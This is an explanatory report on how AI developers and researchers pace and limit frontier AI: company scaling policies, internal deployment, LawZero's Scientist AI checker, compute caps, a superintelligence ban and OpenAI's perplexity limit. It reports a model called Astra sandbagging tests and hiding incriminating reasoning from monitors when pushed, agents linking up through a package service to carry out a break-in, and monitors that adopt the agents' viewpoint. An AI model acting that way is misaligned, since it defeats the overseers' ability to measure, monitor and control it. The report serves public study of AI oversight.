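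In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, still rejects a general halt to AI development (Amodei, 2026). He calls it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does think one company's restraint can spread, since recruits choose employers partly for their safety practices and competitors copy the practices that attract recruits. This seems to conflict with the February argument that a company pausing alone mainly loses influence. Both can be true if competitors copy cheap measures, such as outside evaluation, but not expensive ones, such as giving up months of sales.

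### Companies that set and mark their own tests

The company that benefits from releasing a model also sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The company needs their approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already creating similar risks.

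Companies also revise the thresholds as their models approach them. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of risk, and the 2025 version dropped the lower two, Low and Medium. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says these levels had no practical consequences, but objects to their removal because the full scale helped outsiders see how far a model had come. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the 2025 version is more clearly structured but objects that it does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without such a standard, a company can declare almost any safeguard sufficient.

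Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research twice since February. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI does much of the research but other sources of progress decline, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing, accelerating progress. This is a sensible reading of its purpose, but it means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research and remain below the threshold.

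The companies reply that nobody could have written good thresholds years in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. It has a point, since a rule written in 2023 would have had to cover models and attacks nobody had seen. Anthropic also gives up some control. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, shares the full text with at least 200 employees, and pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. But that review does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of those only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for one.

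Companies that assess themselves do sometimes report unflattering results. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk, and the disclosure is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also assesses its own progress on safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one goal three months early, after comparing its automated search for jailbreaks with the findings of paid outsiders. Readers have to take this comparison largely on trust. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether the safety arguments of every leading developer are good enough, and some people want mandatory audits for this purpose.

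### Tests that miss what a model can do

A threshold is no protection if tests underestimate the model's abilities. The simplest cause is weak testing, as in Anthropic's 2024 lapse. Another is that some abilities, such as doing research, are hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. The company therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy did not yet require one. Treating a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI also did with Astra in August, is probably the best available approach, but it works only while a company is willing to accept false alarms.

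A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating statements there. OpenAI says these results mostly come from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that without such instructions Astra disobeys security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

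The reply is fair as far as Astra's inclinations go. Sandbagging cannot have lowered its hacking rating, since OpenAI gave it the highest rating. The finding is more serious for later models and for abilities on which Astra is still below the threshold. Until now, a company could often assume that a model's reasoning would show if it was holding back. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to examine a model's alignment without relying on its reasoning.

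Companies can change their tests after releasing a model. On 22 September OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card, the document describing the model's safety tests, saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). Testing should improve in this way, but it also means that OpenAI had approved the release using some tests that it replaced within three weeks.

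### Use inside the company

A rule about release applies when a company wants to sell a model, which may be months after the company has started using it internally. The research model behind most of the July break-in was in this period of internal use, before a release rule would have applied. OpenAI had switched off the product safeguards for testing, so its researchers were using its models under looser control than its customers were.

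The critic who objected to the vague safeguards in OpenAI's framework welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal use. But the framework required full safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, as High. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had closely monitored some internal work but had not covered other work that involved tools.

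OpenAI has since added checks before release. In its November account, it divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, it assumes that it does not yet know how well the model behaves and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. Reviewing a model at each stage is better than reviewing it only at release, because OpenAI must have evidence before the model gets access to the company's own code and systems. OpenAI still decides whether the model has passed, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

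Anthropic's policy covers internal use mainly by requiring disclosure. If a model used only in-house poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. The policy does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime. The policy's threshold for misaligned systems fits internal use well because it depends on a system's access and how much people rely on it, as well as its capabilities. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. For systems barely capable of such sabotage, Anthropic accepts that the argument for their safety may rest largely on what they cannot do.

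Withholding a model from the public can widen this gap, because the developer keeps using its most capable system while outsiders lose the chance to discover its faults. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model in November. This is more demanding than delaying a release because the company's own researchers have to do without the model.

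## Building AI without full autonomy and capping computing power

A company that withholds a model from sale has still built it and usually keeps using it in-house. Some researchers would prefer that nobody build the most dangerous kind of system. They propose building highly capable systems without autonomy, so that they answer questions but pursue no aims of their own, or capping the computing power that any system can use.

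### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts without waiting for people, a general one can work in many fields, and an intelligent one does the work well. He expects systems that lack one of these properties to be manageable, and those that lack two to be more so.

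A personal assistant that runs all sorts of errands by itself is autonomous and general, but it may be too weak to do much harm, and its owner can outwit it if it goes wrong. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job, but it can only drive, so a faulty one can crash but can't persuade an engineer not to switch it off. A system could also know a great deal about every subject and remain passive, answering questions without being able to do much on its own. If it produces a bad plan, the plan has no effect unless somebody carries it out.

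Aguirre would use liability law to steer companies away from the full combination. Those who create or host such a system would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this by making a safety case that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Lawmakers could clarify liability fairly quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But Aguirre doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale harm, so he also wants regulators to license the most capable systems.

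The three properties are easier to tell apart in cars than in language models. Each comes in degrees, and a company can sell the same model both as a chatbot and, with tools attached, as an agent. A system that lacks one of the properties can still be dangerous. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive, and a system built only for hacking could break into other companies' computers. His argument is strongest for the extreme case of a system that resists every attempt to stop it, because that would probably require broad ability as well as autonomy.

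*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, while a program that only estimates each player's chances is not. The paper claims that removing any one of the three properties would prevent most kinds of loss of control. It proposes a system called Scientist AI that keeps the intelligence but has very few affordances and no goals.

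### How Scientist AI would be trained

Yoshua Bengio's team thinks that current training methods give AI models goals nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and can pick up human goals from it, such as staying alive. Developers then reward the outputs that people approve of, which can teach a model to flatter or mislead them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets out a training method meant to avoid both problems. The resulting model, the Predictor, takes a question and some context and returns a probability.

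The developer begins by rewriting the training data so that most of it records who claimed what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, without stating whether it is true. The developer would enter only measurements, computed results, and proven statements as facts.

A component called the Explainer then suggests statements that might account for what the company said. These must always include the possibility that the claim is true, and might also include that the company was trying to protect its sales. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, given everything else in the data, such as accident reports. This is supposed to help it learn about the product as well as about how companies talk.

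Several theories will usually fit the data, and the Predictor is meant to weigh all of them. Under Bayes' rule, a theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the prior should fall exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so that a complicated theory needs much better evidence than a simple one. The final answer is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a chemical plant have equal weight, and the chance of an explosion is 1% under the first and 59% under the second. The average is 30%, which is high enough to justify calling an engineer. Ordinary training might produce a model that relies only on the first theory and outputs 1%.

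The training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a requirement the team calls consequence invariance. Otherwise, a system trained to predict well might learn to make its predictions come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. Causing the failure would not earn the Predictor any reward in training, because it learns from a fixed set of past data that its forecasts cannot change. Developers can include the bank's failure in a later version's data like any other event, but they can't use it to score the version that made the forecast. They also can't choose between two versions by comparing how well they do after release. A company selling the system would find that rule hard to follow, since companies normally try out versions on customers and keep the more successful one.

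Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument in the 2026 paper that such training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. In simplified form, the result is:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

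Those numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *C* or *R*. The team argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that are unlikely to fit together by accident, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects. Both arguments are plausible, but the inequality guarantees little until somebody can estimate the two quantities for a real system. The inequality also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and dangers that the training data gives no hint of. The network might hold knowledge that it cannot put into words, and the team accepts that its method only partly solves this problem. The team has also specified what rewriting the data must achieve, but has not yet provided a finished algorithm for doing it.

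### Checking an agent's actions

Companies are unlikely to give up agents, so the most immediate use for a Predictor is to check what agents propose to do. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. Separate software compares these estimates with limits that people have set. It then allows the action, requires more checks or a person's approval, or blocks the action and switches to a safer option.

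In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, the limit applies to the risk an action adds compared with not acting. They measure risk as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A patch that raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while one that raises it from 1% to 20% multiplies them by about 25. An operator who set the limit at a fivefold increase would allow the first patch and block the second.

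OpenAI's monitors already do a similar job, but they are conventional models. When investigators of the July break-in used such a model to read the agents' records, it often adopted the agents' point of view. A Predictor trained as planned should be less prone to this. If an agent wrote that an attack was acceptable because the others were doing it, the Predictor would treat the sentence only as evidence that the agent wrote it, and separately estimate whether anyone had authorised the attack.

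Checking actions individually could still miss a plan made of harmless-looking steps. A short note left on a package service does no damage, and in May it would have taken some foresight to predict that such notes would lead to a break-in. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the software around it would have to supply the relevant history each time. Lu and Bengio recommend combining the Predictor with other controls, including a monitor that receives a copy of the agent's activity over a one-way link.

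TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the checker must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He therefore wants to show that the method works at a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

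The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that a user could turn it into an agent with a simple program. The program prompts the Predictor to predict what someone with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the context, and repeats the process. After a few hundred rounds, the Predictor has in effect run a project just by answering questions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and said that a user might do it inadvertently. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withholding any answer too likely to cause harm. They add that technical measures aren't enough and that society also needs security around the system, regulation and international treaties. The 2026 mathematical argument does not cover agents built from the Predictor.

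The objection is correct, but an agent built this way would have some advantages over today's agents. Its goal would be written in the program, where people can read it, and the Predictor would have no reason to help the agent deceive its checker. The agent could still be dangerous. If the best way to finish a project is to disable the alarms, an honest Predictor may well give that as the best next step. The operator would then depend on the check, and anyone with a copy of the Predictor could leave the check out. Scientist AI is therefore mainly a proposal for preventing goals that arise by accident in training. It does much less to stop someone who wants a dangerous agent, and publishing its parameters would make such an agent easier to build.

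This also complicates Aguirre's legal exemption for passive systems. A model that is passive when its developer sells it can become part of an agent an hour later. Aguirre would apply the stricter liability to those who create or host a system but not to its end users, so courts would have to decide when a customer who builds an agent from a passive model counts as its creator.

### What LawZero has built so far

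Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). LawZero's immediate aim was to build a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models to block harmful actions.

Its resources have grown quickly since then. In July the chip maker Nvidia donated computing power for training and testing parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). *ALL IN 2026* reports that the governments of Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million in September (Fortin, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* adds that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

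There is still no Scientist AI that outsiders can test. In late November, LawZero's research page described several papers but named no released system. In one of the papers, researchers altered the internal activity of existing open-weight models to interfere with a particular sentence, and the models could often identify which one. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

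The first product may lack the safety properties derived in the mathematical argument. In 2025 the team planned to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to suggest explanations and estimate risks, and to train a system from scratch only in the longer term. A fine-tuned model has already learned to imitate and please people, so it could have the tendencies that Scientist AI is designed to avoid. It might still be a useful monitor, but its success would be little evidence that the full design works.

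### Aguirre's caps on computing power

Scientist AI would provide many of AI's benefits without agents, but companies could still build agents, so Aguirre also proposes hard limits on computing power. He calls computing power a "very imperfect" proxy for ability and risk, but authorities can measure and check it much more easily than they can measure intelligence.

He would begin with these figures and adjust them as needed:

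| Measure | Reporting required above | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing that goes into a model's output | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Speed at which a system computes | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Most of the total is training compute, and when Aguirre wrote, in early 2025, no developer had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP on a model. The cap on speed applies to a finished system in use and is meant to prevent a runaway in which an AI does years of work in days. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the common type, could run a model at the reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would correspond to roughly 100,000 of them. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the cap on total computing in 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months.

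Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the necessary hardware. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Governments would set the limits by law and could enforce them largely through the chips themselves.

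Many phones already refuse to run unapproved software, and their owners can lock them remotely if they are stolen. AI chips could have similar features, each built around a secret key inside the chip that nobody can read or copy. An authority could use them in several ways:

- It could license a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip stops until the authority renews the licence.
- It could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster.
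- It could locate a chip by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away.
- It could require a signed certificate showing how much computing a training run used, and with what code and data.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of this system. He also suggests that several authorities could hold parts of the licence, so that no single government could switch off everyone's chips. The authorities would collect data on how much the chips compute, but would not see the models. He still expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and admits that the scheme would look much like nationalising computing within a country. Rival states would also need ways to check each other's compliance.

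### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap limits the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Suppose a government fixes the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses in an illustration in its safety policy. After one year, a developer within the cap can train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods. After two years, the same cap permits nine times as much effective training. If algorithms instead became six times as efficient each year, perhaps because AI was doing more of the research, the cap would permit 36 times as much after two years.

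| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cap needed after 2 years to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 15.6 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The lowest rate in the table comes from a study of image recognition that Aguirre cites. He concedes that if this rate also held for the most capable systems, a limit on computing would not be useful for very long. It may not hold for them, because researchers measure such gains by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result, and a method that saves computing this way doesn't necessarily help produce better results than any so far.

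A government could keep lowering the cap, but it would then have to supervise many more developers. If efficiency triples every year, it improves a hundredfold in a little over four years. If it increases sixfold every year, that takes about two and a half. To keep up, the cap would by then have to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre wants developers only to start reporting. In early 2025, a developer could have reached that total in about four months with 100 of Nvidia's newest chips, which together cost about $5 million. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 30% a year for the same performance, according to another figure Aguirre cites. At that rate, the same cluster would cost about $1.2 million after four years, which many companies and universities could afford.

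A cap on computing power gives people more time, as Aguirre acknowledges. That time helps only if they use it to learn how to control more capable systems or to agree on limits based on what a system can do.

### Computing done while answering

A cap on training compute does not cover the compute a model uses to answer. Without further training, a model can write out much longer reasoning, or attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the best result. Suppose one attempt at finding a flaw in a program takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand attempts take 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one hundred-millionth of a training run at the cap, so adding them to the training total would make almost no difference. But someone who can test whether each attack works may find a flaw in ten thousand attempts that the model would almost never find in one.

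Developers increasingly rely on the computing power that models use for reasoning, and in July the agents with the largest reasoning budgets were the main drivers of the attack on Hugging Face.

Aguirre's cap on speed closes part of the gap. It would prevent a company from using a million chips to get an answer in a minute, but a slower system could still work on the problem for a year. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a system performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, three times the cap on total computing. That cap covers all the computing that goes into an output, so it might rule out a single answer that took many months, but probably not a long series of shorter answers, each building on the one before.

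The authorities would also have to decide where one system ends and another begins. Aguirre intends the speed cap to cover connected networks and the software around them. OpenAI ran its agents as separate systems, but about 1,200 of them connected themselves through a service for installing software. If the cap had applied to each agent separately, the group could have computed at about 1,200 times the permitted speed. Restricting which chips may connect would help against a planned cluster, but these agents exchanged short text messages, which need very little bandwidth.

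Any cap on computing power would apply both to agents and to a Predictor built to check them, so it need not give the agents an advantage. But if the agents got most of their ability from computing for longer in use, the Predictor would need to do the same to keep up, and checking would take a lot of computing power.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, eight months after Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every kind of mental work. The ban would stay in force until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it.

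Hundreds of public figures signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The mix is good evidence that worry about superintelligence isn't confined to one political camp. It is much weaker evidence about whether a ban would work, because most of these people have no special knowledge of how to enforce one.

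Critics object that nobody can say exactly where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins, so a government would not know what to forbid. The statement gives no technical threshold. Aguirre's caps on computing power would provide one that inspectors can check, but it would be imprecise. A harmless model might exceed the cap, and an efficient model might eventually become superintelligent without reaching it.

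Critics also argue that a ban would slow useful research and drive the rest underground. Some useful research would certainly suffer, because a very capable general system could help scientists. Supporters answer that narrower or passive systems could provide many of the same benefits. This is more convincing for systems that already exist, such as those that predict protein shapes, than for Scientist AI. The objection about underground research is weaker for now, because a secret project would need tens of thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. That objection will become stronger if efficient algorithms make large clusters unnecessary.

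The conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to apply. The statement does not specify which scientists must agree or how a government would measure public support, and experts currently disagree widely about the danger. Researchers could not test a superintelligent system while building one was banned, so they would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Bengio's mathematical argument is an early attempt at such a theory. The signatories would presumably accept a long wait, since they want developers to prove safety first, but people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases would believe that each year of waiting leads to preventable deaths.

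No government has enacted such a ban, although members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills for one in September 2026. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement between them could follow. He expects it would take an intense public education campaign, or a major disaster caused by AI, to persuade enough people of this.

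## OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity

A ban on superintelligence needs a way to tell how intelligent a model is, and a cap on computing power limits only the resources used to build and run it. OpenAI has proposed judging the model itself by how well it predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 with scores for its models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go past until people are better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

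### Two principles for limiting superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea part of a broader plan on 30 November. The first principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is that developers should limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

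Unlike the thresholds, which are meant for models that might misbehave, the limit relative to people would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman fear that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. For instance, a government might get excellent advice from such a system but have no way to tell when to reject it.

Perplexity is a better basis for the thresholds than for a limit relative to people. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people, and perplexity has no such reference point. Someone guessing the next word of an unfamiliar computer program would probably do worse than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which nobody would call superintelligent. Developers would need another way to compare models with people to apply the first principle.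 Altman seems to accept that this part is unfinished. In a post on X quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and says he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term.

### How log-perplexity works

During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that this makes the model very well calibrated, so that events it rates as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. OpenAI's scores are for the base model, before any later training.

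To score a model, the developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and has the model predict it one token at a time. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*n* is the number of tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a log-perplexity of 0 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

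Suppose a model predicts a line of code that is four tokens long, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 5%. Its log-perplexity is 0.97 and its perplexity is 2.65, which corresponds to an average probability of 38% per token. This is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average of 59% because the 5% token reduces it more.

If the model raises the probability it gives the hardest token from 5% to 10%, its log-perplexity falls to 0.80. Raising the probability of one of the easy tokens from 90% to 95% lowers the score by only about 0.01. So once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it has to improve mostly on tokens that are hard to guess without following the content, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the function a program needs next. This is a large part of why researchers treat how well a model predicts text as a sign of intelligence.

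### The abilities that OpenAI links to each score

The main text of Pachocki's post does not give the base of the logarithm, but it equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning researchers normally compute with natural logarithms. On that assumption, OpenAI's figures convert as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
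|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Making good use of written, step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

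If OpenAI used base 2 instead, the average probabilities would be about 50% for GPT-3.5, 53% for GPT-4, 59% for the later model and 62% for the expected range.

An improvement from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage. With natural logarithms, the model at 0.76 would give a typical stretch of 100 tokens about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

Pachocki begins his account earlier, with GPT-2, arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples. He gives no scores for them because OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code, and because of how the two models were trained, their predictions of code are not a good guide to their general ability.

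Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at these scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a stronger comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had foreseen which abilities would appear at which scores. A handful of models from one company can't show that an ability depends on a particular score, especially since OpenAI changed the later stages of its training over the same period.

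This makes it hard to justify any exact limit, because nobody can show that a model at 0.70 will be dangerous or that one at 0.72 will be safe. Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason to slow down. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people look for flaws in the safety cases, by the time anyone first uses one of these models.

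Pachocki also thinks there may not be much time. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions its staff had long thought about arrived one after another in a single chat thread. He believes something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, since researchers there have often missed simple ideas for years. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace.

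The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because researchers have to test a new pretraining method on expensive chips, while mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

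### Advantages over computing caps and benchmarks

Unlike a fixed cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improve. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70 and a new method let them reach that score with a third of the computing power, they would still have to stop there. Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally. Tenobrus is not sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI, but considers it much better than computing power alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

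Benchmarks become outdated as models improve. GPT-2 would have failed nearly every modern test, and by about the time of GPT-4, the tests from GPT-2's day could no longer separate good models from better ones. By contrast, a developer can compute perplexity for weak and strong models alike. Benchmarks also can't test for abilities that nobody has thought of, which are Pachocki's main worry.

A developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop the run when the model reaches the limit. The company policies described earlier mostly depend on tests of a finished model, which employees may already be using.

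Several people who are often critical of AI companies welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its rivals can now see more clearly how far it has got.

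### Gains in ability that the score misses

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scores much better than GPT-5.2.

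If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's perplexity score, OpenAI could have kept that promise for nearly three years while building reasoning models far more capable than GPT-4. The company knew early how important training models to reason would be. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that results from a mid-2023 research project convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime.

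Pachocki answers that later training mostly draws out abilities that a pretrained model already has. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, which led OpenAI to develop the skill further. This argument has some merit, and it would explain why reasoning models came after GPT-4 rather than after GPT-2. But a safety limit has to account for what a system can do once its developer has finished training it. If later training can bring out that much more ability at the same score, the limit would have to be strict enough to allow for gains nobody has yet made, or developers would have to combine it with direct tests of hacking, research and other skills. OpenAI also proposes using other measurements, but it has not said which ones or how much weight they would get.

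The score also isn't tied to any task. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts internet text well will also predict popular mistakes. This is a good reason not to use perplexity to measure quality, but it matters less for a limit on ability, because a model that can identify a false claim and predict who will repeat it is more capable than one that can do neither.

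A less obvious weakness is that the score changes less for a given gain in intelligence as a model gets closer to the score a perfect model would get. That score is above 0 because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice between two equally good names for a variable. Pachocki does not know how far above 0 it is.

If the floor for OpenAI's test text is 0.50, a model at 0.76 is 0.26 above it, and going down to 0.69 removes 27% of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.60, the same step removes 44%. Regulators who set limits at equal intervals could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability without realising it. They would have to put the later limits closer together, but they wouldn't know how close.

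### Scores on a company's private code

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the code, and other companies haven't published comparable figures.

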